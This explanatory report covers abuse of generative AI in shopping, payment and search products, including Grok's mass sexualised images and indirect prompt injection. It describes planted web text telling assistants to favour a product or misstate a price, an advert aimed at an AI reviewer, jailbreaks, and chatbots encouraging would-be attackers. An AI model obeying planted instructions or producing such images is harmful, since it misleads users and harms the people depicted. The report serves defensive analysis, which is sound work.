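# Policy violations, payment abuse and malicious prompts in generative AI built into search, commerce and payment platforms

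## Where does generative AI sit in search, shopping, cloud and payments?

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or other media in response to a request. Most people first used it through a standalone chatbot. As of late 2026, companies have built it into search engines, online shops, customer service and payment apps, and many businesses rent it from cloud providers to run inside their own products. Some users of these products try to get output that the provider's rules forbid. Fraudsters target the payments, refunds and bills that pass through them. Others plant instructions in web pages, reviews or emails, hoping that someone else's AI will read and follow them.

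### From language model to agent

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting a likely next piece and adding it to the text so far. Its output depends on its context, which is all the text it has at that moment, including the operator's instructions, the user's request, and any retrieved material, such as web pages, product listings or emails. The model receives all of this as one sequence. Developers label the parts and train the model to give their own instructions more weight than a stranger's web page, but the model can get this distinction wrong because it is only learned from training.

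A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer describes functions it can request, such as searching the web, opening a page or putting an item in a basket. In a tool call, the model outputs a request for one of these functions in an agreed format, and ordinary software around the model carries out the request and puts the result back into the context. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a browser or a payment service, to carry out a task for someone, often over dozens of calls. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, a chatbot helps to word an email, while an agent could in theory receive a colleague's message, work out the answer and send it.

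Businesses that rent a model from a cloud provider usually pay by the amount of text it processes. Their software identifies itself with a secret key, and the provider bills the key's owner. The provider cannot easily tell from the key alone who is using it.

### One purchase, from question to dispute

Suppose a shopper asks a search engine or a chatbot for a waterproof jacket under $150. The system fetches pages, reviews and merchants' product data, and the model writes an answer from them. The answer names a handful of jackets out of thousands and a seller for each, so much of the choice is made before the shopper spends anything. When OpenAI first put a Buy button into ChatGPT, it said that the chatbot would weigh availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller and whether the merchant had enabled the button (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out 'instant' purchases directly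 from ChatGPT*). Merchants supply some of this information about themselves.

An agent can then fill the basket, including the size, colour, quantity and delivery address. Sometimes one company's AI hands this step over to another's. When a shopper picks a Walmart item inside Gemini, Google's assistant, Walmart's own agent Sparky takes over the basket, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026).

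At checkout, the AI may send the shopper to the merchant's site to pay, show a payment button inside the chat, or open the merchant's site in a browser and fill in the form much as a person would. The merchant then passes the card details to a payment processor, which sends a request through the card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment. This process, called card authorisation, normally takes seconds.

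ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, adds steps before the bank's decision. According to *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (Pogorelec, 2026), the user registers a card once, then reviews the items, total and chosen card before each purchase and approves it with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the purchase is charged to the real card. Neither the agent nor the merchant sees the real number. The merchant's fraud filter may still refuse the order, since many shops have tuned their filters to stop any automated checkout.

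If the jacket never arrives, or the cardholder denies having ordered it, the cardholder can dispute the payment with the bank. The bank may then reverse the payment, which is called a chargeback. The merchant can contest the claim with evidence such as a delivery record, but a merchant that has shipped the jacket and loses the dispute ends up without the jacket or the money. At this stage too, the customer may use a chatbot to write the complaint, and the merchant may use another to handle it.

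### What is in use in late 2026

OpenAI has launched, withdrawn and relaunched payments in little more than a year. It opened Instant Checkout to US users in September 2025, starting with sellers on the marketplace Etsy and promising to add over a million merchants on the shop platform Shopify. Users could click Buy on a suggested product and confirm order, delivery and payment without leaving the chat. The research firm Forrester found that use among US consumers stayed low from debut to withdrawal. Walmart said that visits ended in a purchase about a third as often for products it sold inside the chat as for those that shoppers had to click through to buy. On 4 March 2026 OpenAI removed the feature and left payment to merchants' own checkouts. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* points to the lack of stock information as one gap in the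 product, even though OpenAI had named availability among its ranking factors.

The Wallet is a more cautious second attempt. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) reports that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. At first, however, only US subscribers to the Pro plan can use the Wallet, through OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots.

In January 2026 Google launched the Universal Commerce Protocol, a shared technical format for shops and AI services, with Etsy, Shopify, Target, Wayfair and Walmart. It planned to let shoppers pay through Google Pay inside Gemini or AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search. MediaPost's *Google Agentic Updates Support Shorter AI Commerce Timelines* (2026) reported that a "Universal Cart", also an open standard, followed in September. Forrester's timeline, which runs to the spring of 2026, also lists two smaller entrants. Perplexity,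 an AI search company, launched Instant Buy with PayPal in November 2025, and Microsoft announced Copilot Checkout with the payment processor Stripe in January 2026.

Amazon blocks outside agents and develops its own. Its assistant Rufus can compare products and buy one automatically when the price falls to a level the customer set. A separate feature, Buy for Me, completes purchases on other merchants' sites using the customer's Amazon address and card. Some of those merchants objected when Amazon began testing it in 2025.

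Meta arrived last, launching Muse, a personal agent, in the United States on 8 September 2026. Ten days later the app reached first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). Muse can browse, choose and check out for a shopper, in its own app or inside WhatsApp. An analysis of its code found three checkout modes, one of which sends Shopify orders through Google's protocol, according to Rijo's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only* (2026). Two weeks after the launch, Meta agreed with Shopify to use its Shop Pay checkout, while Amazon blocked Muse from its store, according to Albu's *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (2026).

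These products give a lot of advice but, in the West, make very few payments. Agents placed about one in 6,150 orders on Black Friday, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday, compared with $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same days a year earlier, according to *New York Times* figures cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Agent orders therefore made up about one dollar in 2,000, or less if Stripe's total has grown since. Stripe's head of economic research called agent shopping a three-month-old technology and expressed satisfaction with its growth.

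Referrals from AI services to retailers are growing fast but remain a small share of traffic. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) counted 91% more clicks from AI services to US retail sites than a year before, and found that these visits converted 72% better than others, up from 17% better in 2025. Wahba's *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (2026) cites an analysis by the consultancy Bain, which found that AI assistants account for less than 1% of retailers' web traffic. Click counts probably understate the influence of AI, since they miss shoppers who ask a chatbot and then go straight to a familiar store. PYMNTS found that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases were completed on Amazon's own website.

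Adobe's high conversion figure and Walmart's low one look contradictory, but they measure different things. Adobe's visitors left the AI and paid at the shop. Walmart's disappointing sales were the ones that shoppers had to complete inside the chat. Both fit a public that lets AI narrow the choice and prefers to pay somewhere it knows. (People who click through from a chatbot may also have been readier to buy in the first place, so Adobe's comparison does not show that the AI caused the sale.)

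China is further along. By February 2026, Alipay's AI payment service had passed 120 million transactions, most of them from Qwen, Alibaba's AI app, where people mainly ordered food and drink. It is unclear how many of these an agent completed unattended, but the volume suggests that the technology isn't what keeps the Western share tiny. In Europe and America at the end of 2026, however, recommendations are a far bigger target for attackers than payments.

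### Three kinds of abuse

A policy violation is a use or output of an AI product that the provider's published rules forbid. For example, a user might get a chatbot to write a convincing message that impersonates a bank, to send to the bank's customers. Payment abuse means gaining money, goods or paid service by misusing a payment, refund, billing or payout feature. A thief might copy a company's cloud key and run models at the company's expense, which does not require tricking an AI. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in content that an AI reads while working for someone else. A seller might hide text in a product page that tells shopping assistants to prefer that product. Such planted text already appears on the live web.

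| Abuse | Usual attacker | Who may be harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Policy violation | The user of the AI product | Third parties whom the output deceives or depicts; the platform |
| Payment abuse | A dishonest customer, a fake merchant, or a thief with a stolen card, account or key | The merchant, the account holder, the card-issuing bank or the platform |
| Indirect prompt injection | Anyone who can write something the AI will read | The user first; then honest rival sellers, and the merchant or bank if the user disputes a purchase |

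The categories overlap because injection is a method and payment abuse is a result. For example, planted text that leads an agent to buy from a fraudster belongs to both.

People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, in which the user is the attacker and uses a prompt to try to make a model break its own rules. With indirect injection, the user has done nothing wrong and is usually the victim. Suspending the user's account makes sense after a jailbreak, but after an indirect injection it punishes the wrong person.

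A plain scam differs from both. A fake shop with invented reviews and an impossible discount contains false statements but no instructions to an AI. An AI that accepts those statements as true will pass them on. An assistant that treated everything it retrieved as information and never as a command would resist every injection. The fake shop could still fool it, because its job is to read what shops and reviewers write about products.

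### Why permissions decide the damage

The harm that a planted sentence or false review can do depends heavily on which tool calls the surrounding software will carry out. An AI that only summarises pages can mislead its user, who may then make a bad purchase but still has to make it themselves. An AI that can also read an inbox has access to private messages and password-reset links, and if it can send mail, it may pass them on. An AI that holds a payment credential can spend money itself.

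Meta's Muse has separate permissions for connecting a shop, reading the inbox and authorising a purchase. Each purchase needs its own approval, even if the user has already linked the shop and saved a card, as GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains. OpenAI's Wallet also requires approval for every purchase. This should help users catch a wrong total or an unwanted item, but it protects them much less against a bad recommendation. The Wallet's approval screen lists the items, the total and the card. A shopper who sees the jacket the agent recommended, at the price it quoted, has little reason to refuse, even if something the agent read skewed the recommendation.

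Users may not always approve each purchase, either. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026). Rufus already buys at a preset price, and Alibaba's payment protocol lets a user set conditions under which an agent later pays on its own. If software enforces a spending limit, the limit caps the loss, so an agent allowed $200 a week can waste at most $200 a week.

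Agents also buy the wrong thing without being attacked. In the autumn of 2026, Visa tested 22 agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba reported that only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase that met the shopper's needs or in a suitable suggestion. Many agents misread what the shopper wanted or failed to ask an obvious question. A merchant or bank reviewing a disputed order therefore cannot infer an attack from the agent's bad choice. Shoppers seem wary of letting AI buy for them, since 54% of adults have used it for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle a transaction.

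## How do AI products come to produce content their rules forbid?

Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, last modified in December 2024, for example, bans four kinds of use. The first covers dangerous or illegal activity, including child sexual abuse material, help in making intimate images without consent, and instructions for getting illegal goods. The second covers threats to computer security, including phishing, malware and attempts to get past safety filters. The third covers sexually explicit, hateful, violent and harassing material, and the fourth covers fraud, impersonation and other deception. Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

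Many of these bans depend on facts that do not appear in the output. Impersonating someone breaks the policy only if the user conceals the impersonation and means to deceive. A lender breaks it by letting a model refuse loans without human supervision, even if every refusal letter is polite and accurate. Software that checks only the text cannot detect the intent to deceive or the lack of supervision.

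The social network X applies a narrower rule to Grok, the chatbot built into it by its sister company xAI. In January 2026, an X spokesperson told reporters that people who prompt Grok to make illegal content face the same consequences as people who upload it, including permanent suspension, according to TechSpot. This rule depends on whether the content is legal. Google also bans legal pornography, whereas xAI has offered a "Spicy Mode" for sexual material since August 2025.

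### Three routes to a violation

Most familiarly, a user asks for forbidden content. Sometimes the product complies, and sometimes the user needs a jailbreak. Specialists in online abuse don't think this takes much skill, according to *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026). The study involved 43 experts from 15 countries and held one six-hour workshop for each of five fields between March 2024 and January 2025: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. Participants filled in cards about their experiences with generative AI and the changes they expected, discussed how attackers might use it, and wrote short optimistic stories set two years ahead. The researchers then looked for common themes in the transcripts, cards and stories.

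Participants reported that people with little technical knowledge could often jailbreak mainstream models. They also said generative AI multiplies what one abuser can do. A romance scammer who once wrote to a few victims by hand can now supervise chatbots that write to many. One participant said abusers were moving to open-source models as commercial chatbots gained safeguards. People can run these models themselves, with fewer restrictions and no provider to refuse requests or close accounts.

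Four of the five researchers work at Google, and the workshops took place in Google offices. Such a study shows how experienced people reason about abuse, but it cannot measure how common the abuse is. Newer models have also replaced the ones the participants described.

A model can also produce forbidden content when nobody asked for it. A parent who requests a bedtime story might get a gruesome scene. One of the extremism experts described a much more serious case, in which chatbots designed to be supportive encouraged users who talked of carrying out attacks. Those users were not blameless, but they didn't need to trick the chatbots, which already tended to agree with them. Suspending a user doesn't correct that tendency, so the developer has to change the model.

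The third route is for a business to rent a model through the cloud and build a forbidden service on it, such as an app that undresses people in photographs or a chatbot that works through a list of scam victims. The people who use the service may never see the model provider's rules. The provider has to work out what the business is running from the requests it receives. Many of the requests in a romance scam are friendly messages that would be harmless in any other context.

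### How providers enforce the rules

Developers start enforcing the rules before anybody uses the product. They can remove harmful material from the training data, and they can train the model further to refuse certain requests. This training makes refusals more likely but doesn't guarantee them, which is why jailbreaks can work.

Most providers therefore add safety classifiers, separate models that score prompts or outputs for likely rule-breaking. An input classifier can stop a request before the main model processes it, and an output classifier can catch a bad answer to a request that looked harmless. Older tools are less useful for generated content. Platforms find known images of child abuse by comparing each upload with a shared list of digital fingerprints. This worked tolerably for years because several hundred thousand images kept circulating, but a newly generated image has no fingerprint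 on the list. Classifiers also have weaknesses, and some advertisers have planted text in their adverts to sway the AI that reviews them.

If a classifier flags a request, the provider can block it immediately, save it for review, or both. For consumer products, Google combines automated detection with human review. After confirming a violation, it notifies the user in the product or by email. If the user repeatedly violates the rules, Google can restrict their access to its AI products or to their whole Google account. The restriction notice includes a link to appeal.

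Business customers get a different procedure, which depends on the model they rent. Google Cloud sorts models into three classes. Most of Google's own models are in the ordinary class. The "Google Frontier Models" class currently contains only one version of Gemini 4 Argon, labelled "Cyber Permissive". The "Advanced AI" class covers powerful models from other companies, including all versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable and of OpenAI's GPT Astra and GPT Sol.

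| | Ordinary Google models | Google Frontier Models | Other companies' Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Google may log | Prompts, after a classifier flags suspicious activity | Prompts and responses | All prompts and responses |
| Longest storage | 90 days | 30 days, inside the customer's own environment | 30 days |
| Who is exempt | Customers with a master agreement, from this logging by default | The same customers, from human review by default | Projects that the model's provider approves for zero data retention |

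For ordinary and Advanced AI models, authorised Google employees may read flagged prompts and ask the customer to explain them. If the abuse is severe or recurs, or the customer does not fix the problem, Google may suspend or end the customer's access. Customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share their data with Anthropic so that it can also look for abuse.

These exemptions depend more on the customer's contract than on the risk of misuse. Large companies are typically the ones that negotiate master agreements, and they can send an enormous number of requests. Without logs, Google will find it harder to prove that such a customer is running a forbidden service. There is still a decent argument for the exemptions, since Google knows who these customers are and can sue them, and a hospital or bank has good reason not to want strangers reading its prompts. Suspension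 can also punish the wrong customer, because thieves sometimes use stolen accounts to make forbidden content.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a provider handles 1 billion requests, of which 0.01%, or 100,000, break the rules. Its classifier catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else. (These numbers are invented, but they would describe a good classifier.) It catches 95,000 violations and misses 5,000. It also flags 0.1% of 999.9 million harmless requests, which comes to 999,900. The share of flags that are right is therefore

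95,000 ÷ (95,000 + 999,900) ≈ 8.7%.

The classifier rarely flags a harmless request, but there are almost 10,000 harmless requests for every violation. If violations made up 1% of requests, about 91% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. A provider that advertises its classifier's accuracy without saying how common violations are tells users very little about how likely a flag is to be correct.

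If the provider suspended an account for every flag, and each flag came from a different person, it would suspend more than ten innocent users for each guilty one. Having people check all 1,094,900 flags, at one minute each, would take about 18,200 hours, or a full working day for nearly 2,300 reviewers. A second, more careful classifier could first reduce the number of flags to check, but it would also discard some real violations.

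Waiting for repeated flags helps less than one might expect. If errors occur at random, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one false flag and a 26% chance of two or more. But the errors probably aren't random, since a novelist who writes about murder or a nurse who asks about overdoses is likely to trigger the same classifier repeatedly. A rule against repeated violations is fair only if a person has confirmed each violation.

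Appeals can correct some of these mistakes, but the reviewer needs to see the original request. The logs that worry privacy-minded customers could therefore also help clear them. Appeals only reveal wrongful flags, because the 5,000 people whose violations were missed will not appeal. To find those violations, a provider depends on reports from victims and on checking samples of traffic that no classifier flagged.

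The experts in the workshops run by Kelley and colleagues considered automated moderation both necessary and dangerous. One child-safety participant said that reports were sometimes growing by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources did not grow. Many participants wanted AI to make the easy decisions, cover languages for which no human moderator is available, and spare staff the most traumatic material. A harassment expert feared that executives would see cheap software handling the worst content and expensive people deciding whether a poem was hateful, and would fire the people. Participants also expected more automated moderation to require new ways to appeal.

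### Grok on X, from December 2025

In late 2025, a user could use a few plain words to ask Grok's account on X to alter a photograph of a real person, and the account would post the result publicly. Towards the end of December, users began sending it large numbers of requests to undress women and children or pose them sexually. Interest surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk, who controls both X and the company that makes Grok, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

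*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. The reporters ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images, one to find women and the other to judge whether the image was sexual, and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images, or 41%, were sexualised images of women.

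The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher number. It sampled 20,000 images at random from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January. Using AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that this scales up to about 3 million sexualised images, including an estimated 23,338 of children.

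Some of the gap comes from definitions. CCDH included men and children, and it counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear as sexual. According to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*, it did not examine the prompts or original photographs, or establish who had consented, so nobody knows how many of the 3 million images were non-consensual. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, but that number is extrapolated from 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the pictures CCDH counted may not meet a legal definition of abuse material. On the other hand, both studies looked only at what Grok posted in public and missed whatever users made privately in its app. Despite these uncertainties, the order of magnitude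 seems right, and the scale is appalling.

On 8 January, X restricted image creation through the Grok account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. About a week later, it announced that nobody could use the account any longer to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in other close-fitting clothes. The restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, and images from deleted posts remained available to anyone with the direct address.

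The problem continued after the winter. In June a *Wired* investigation found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). In July xAI took the unusual step of suing one of its own users, a 67-year-old man it accuses of using Grok to sexualise images of adults and children, according to 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026).

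Classifier error is a poor excuse for what happened in January. False alarms far outnumber real violations in the invented example because violations there are so rare, but they were much more common on X. Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images broke X's rules, violations would make up 4% of everything Grok posted, and more than 97% of the example classifier's flags would be correct. For images of children, which made up about 0.5% of CCDH's sample, four in five flags would be correct. The companies could have blocked suspected violations with modest disruption to other users. Vergnolle reports that, according to internal documents, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

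### What regulators have done about Grok

Canada has finished its investigation. In June 2026 the Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards and that both companies had violated federal privacy law. The commissioner recommended suspending the tool until safeguards were in place, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. xAI committed to proactive monitoring but accepted only some of the recommendations. *Canada says xAI's Grok broke privacy law over Deepfake images* (Mullick, 2026) notes that the commissioner cannot fine the companies or compel changes.

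Regulators with more power have moved more slowly. Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, opened a case against X on 12 January. According to the law firm Katten, the Act treats an AI image that a user shares on a social network the same as a human-made one, but it doesn't cover some chatbots that interact only with their own user. By 14 October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the regulator had narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, setting aside the duties to protect children from pornography after X closed a gap in its age checks. It had not yet issued a provisional finding. If it finds a breach, it can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

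The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports, and Vergnolle found no assessment of Grok in any of them. One report rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. As of 3 December 2026, the Commission had not reached a decision. A separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect that week.

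French police searched X's Paris office on 3 February in a criminal inquiry into Grok's sexual deepfakes and other alleged offences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). Musk did not appear when summoned for questioning on 20 April. In May the prosecutor passed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, X's former chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). In the United States, Virginia and Oregon are suing Musk's companies over the deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk's AI hauled into court over sexual deepfakes* (2026).

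### Too much blocking or too little?

Weak enforcement is the better-documented complaint. Grok is the clearest example. In another, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) gives the preliminary view that Meta failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam adverts, some of which used AI-generated impersonations of public figures to promote investments. Millions of deceptive adverts had produced billions of impressions in the EU, and evidence suggested that the risk had stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual risk reports. Meta can still contest the findings. Vergnolle concludes that Europe may need to enforce its existing laws before it writes new ones. The Grok case supports this, because X was already required to assess its risks when the images appeared.

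The opposite complaint is that providers block too much, which harms people with legitimate reasons to write about sex, violence or crime. There is less evidence for this, partly because refused users usually give up or reword the request, leaving no public trace. Still, because violations are rare, some over-blocking is almost certain wherever a provider acts on flags alone, and the worries of Kelley's experts about poems and other grey areas also suggest that it happens.

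The same filter can be both too strict and too lax. X's ban on revealing clothing would stop a swimwear model from editing her own publicity photo, while Grok went on making other sexualised pictures of women who had never agreed to any. Software can recognise clothing, but the wrong lies in the lack of consent, which a picture does not show. Making the filter stricter or looser reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Requiring proof that the person in the photo has agreed would reduce both, but it would add a step for users that a company chasing record traffic may not want.

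The two errors also do different amounts of harm at different steps. A user who is wrongly refused one picture loses a few minutes, while a woman whose undressed image is made public may never be able to withdraw it. That is a reason to refuse such images even on fairly weak suspicion. Wrongly suspending an account does more harm than refusing one picture, particularly to a business that runs its customer service on a rented model, so the provider should have a person confirm the violation first and answer appeals quickly.

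## How does text planted in a web page become a command to an AI?

Suppose a shopper asks an agent for a waterproof jacket under $150, and one shop has added a sentence to its product page telling AI assistants to recommend its own jacket. The sentence reaches the model in a few ordinary steps:

1. The software around the model puts the developer's instructions and the shopper's request into the context.
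2. The model outputs a tool call to open the shop's page.
3. The software downloads the page, often reduces it to plain text, and adds the result to the context.
4. The model produces its next output from everything in the context, including the shop's sentence.
5. If that output is another tool call, the software carries it out with whatever permissions the shopper has granted.

At step 4, the model may treat the sentence as information about the page or follow it as though the shopper had written it. The shop needs no access to the shopper's account or device. The sentence also stays in the context, so text the agent read while comparing jackets can still affect what it does at checkout.

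A person looking at the same page may see nothing odd. *Hidden prompts in web content* (Saxton, 2026) describes an experiment in which a fake council page about bin collections contained six planted instructions, most of them invisible to a human visitor. The software that extracted the page's text dropped two of them and passed the other four to the model as ordinary page text, alongside the collection days. A resident would have seen that the service cost £52 a year, but the model also received an instruction to say that it was free.

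### Why nobody can patch it like an ordinary bug

Prompt injection resembles an older flaw called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. If a site pastes whatever a visitor types into one of these commands, the visitor can type a command of their own and perhaps read everybody's records. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the site sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

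In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned developers not to expect a cure for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, one of the centre's technical directors, explains that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions. Labelling retrieved text, training the model and screening for suspicious phrases all make attacks less likely to work, but unlike parameterised queries, none of them covers every possible wording. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully fix the problem.

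The post suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who has less. The shop in the example cannot spend the shopper's money, but the agent may be able to. David C therefore advises developers to work out the worst that could happen if an attacker had direct access to every tool the model can call. If they cannot accept that risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

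Developers can still stop some attacks. The confusion is in the model, but the software around it is ordinary code, which they can fix. They can take the payment tool away from an agent that only compares jackets, for example, or enforce a spending limit. But companies may skip this work. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, well over a decade after they were first described, because so many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build AI into most of their applications just as carelessly.

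Even a model that always knew which text came from a web page couldn't simply ignore the instructions there, because people often want an agent to follow them. Recipes and software installation guides consist of instructions, and a checkout page includes instructions to enter a postcode and choose a delivery date. An agent that ignored every instruction on a page would be safe from planted text, but it couldn't complete a purchase. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's request, and an attacker can write one that appears to do so.

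### How often people plant instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most detailed count of planted instructions so far. They used software to search about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. Two reviewers sorted the matches, handling groups of near-identical ones together, to remove tutorials, news stories and other pages that only discuss the subject. More than half of the matches from the archive were false alarms.

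That left 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. The headline figures of 15,387 instructions on 11,722 pages also include results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. The researchers searched those two specifically for planted instructions, so the extra cases help show what people plant but not how common it is.

The true rate is probably higher than one in 124,000. The search could find only known phrases, so it missed unfamiliar wording, most other languages and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also has little from social networks or pages that require a login. A hostile site could show its planted text only to certain AI agents and give the archive's crawler a clean copy.

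An average over the whole web is also a poor guide to the pages a shopping agent visits. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites than on obscure ones, but shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates even near the top of the rankings. Banking and air travel sites had comparatively low rates. Attackers targeting shopping agents will also try to get their pages into the search results those agents use, which makes an encounter far more likely than if the agents picked pages from the archive at random.

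Site operators planted about 81% of the instructions in the Common Crawl sample. Another 18% were in material that outsiders supply to a platform, such as job adverts and marketplace listings, and about 2% were in comments and other user posts. The outsiders' share matters most for online marketplaces, because an honest platform may still deliver a dishonest seller's instruction to a customer's agent from an address the customer trusts.

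*AI threats in the wild*, which Google published in April 2026, reports 32% more cases of malicious text planted in web pages in February 2026 than in November 2025. Google scanned several snapshots from Common Crawl, which releases one each month containing 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for typical phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether each suspicious passage belonged naturally on the page, and had people check the results.

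This widely repeated figure is hard to interpret because Google gives no absolute numbers. A 32% rise could be from 25 cases to 33, which chance could easily produce, or from 2,500 to 3,300, which would be much stronger evidence. Google also does not say whether it counted pages or sites, which matters a great deal because one operator can put the same text on every page of a site. Khodayari and colleagues found one standard wording on 1,463 pages belonging to two sites, so if Google counted pages, a single site like these could account for the whole increase.

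Khodayari and colleagues looked up older Internet Archive copies of pages that contained planted text in October 2025, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained planted text. This shows that many planted instructions last. The comparison leaves out text that people planted and removed before October 2025, so it can't show how fast the number of planted instructions is growing.

### What the planted text is for

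Most planted instructions have nothing to do with fraud. Khodayari and colleagues sorted theirs by apparent aim, and some instructions had more than one.

| Aim | Instructions | Typical goal |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI | 8,894 | Make it produce random or endless text |
| Protecting content or personal data | 4,093 | Stop it from copying a page or training on it |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 | Expose an automated job application |
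| Unclear | 2,632 | Replace its task with an unrelated one |
| Promotion | 1,521 | Make it favour a product or write a good review |
| Obtaining secrets | 13 | Make it disclose passwords or private instructions |

Much of this text comes from site owners who resent AI companies collecting their work and want to spoil the result. It counts as indirect prompt injection, but few people would call a writer an attacker for trying to keep a crawler off a blog. The 1,521 attempts at promotion, about a tenth of the total, matter most for search and shopping. None of the categories is for payment.

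Google's impression was similar. It found mostly pranks and experiments by individual site owners, along with businesses promoting themselves and writers who wanted to keep AI away or add useful context to its summaries. It saw only a few attempts to steal data, all much cruder than the methods security researchers published in 2025. The agreement between the two scans is only somewhat reassuring, because both used the same archive and would miss the same kinds of attack.

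Security companies report more hostile cases. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, ranks cases by the harm the attacker intended. It rates nonsense output as low, biased hiring decisions and reviews as medium, scams and unauthorised payments as high, and destroying data or leaking confidential information as critical. The most common aim was still irrelevant output, at 28.6%, followed by data destruction at 14.2% and getting past an AI content moderator at 9.5%.

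Unit 42 used its own monitoring data and published percentages without totals, so readers can't tell how many cases 9.5% represents. A company that monitors the web for threats may also find more malicious pages than a general archive contains. This could explain why moderation is the third most common aim in Unit 42's data but has no category in the work of Khodayari and colleagues.

Unit 42's severity levels describe how bad the result would be if an attack worked, not how likely it is to work. Unit 42 ranked attacks by aim because it had little information on which ones succeed. For example, a command on a hobbyist's page for any AI reading it to delete its database counts as critical, although few AI systems that read hobby pages can delete a database. Google saw similar commands and thought them unlikely to succeed.

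### The advert that tried to sway its reviewer

Unit 42's most worrying case is a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page also contained 24 separate attempts to plant instructions meant to make an AI system that checks adverts approve one it should reject. Unit 42 first reported the page in December 2025 and believes it is the first known attempt of this kind on the live web.

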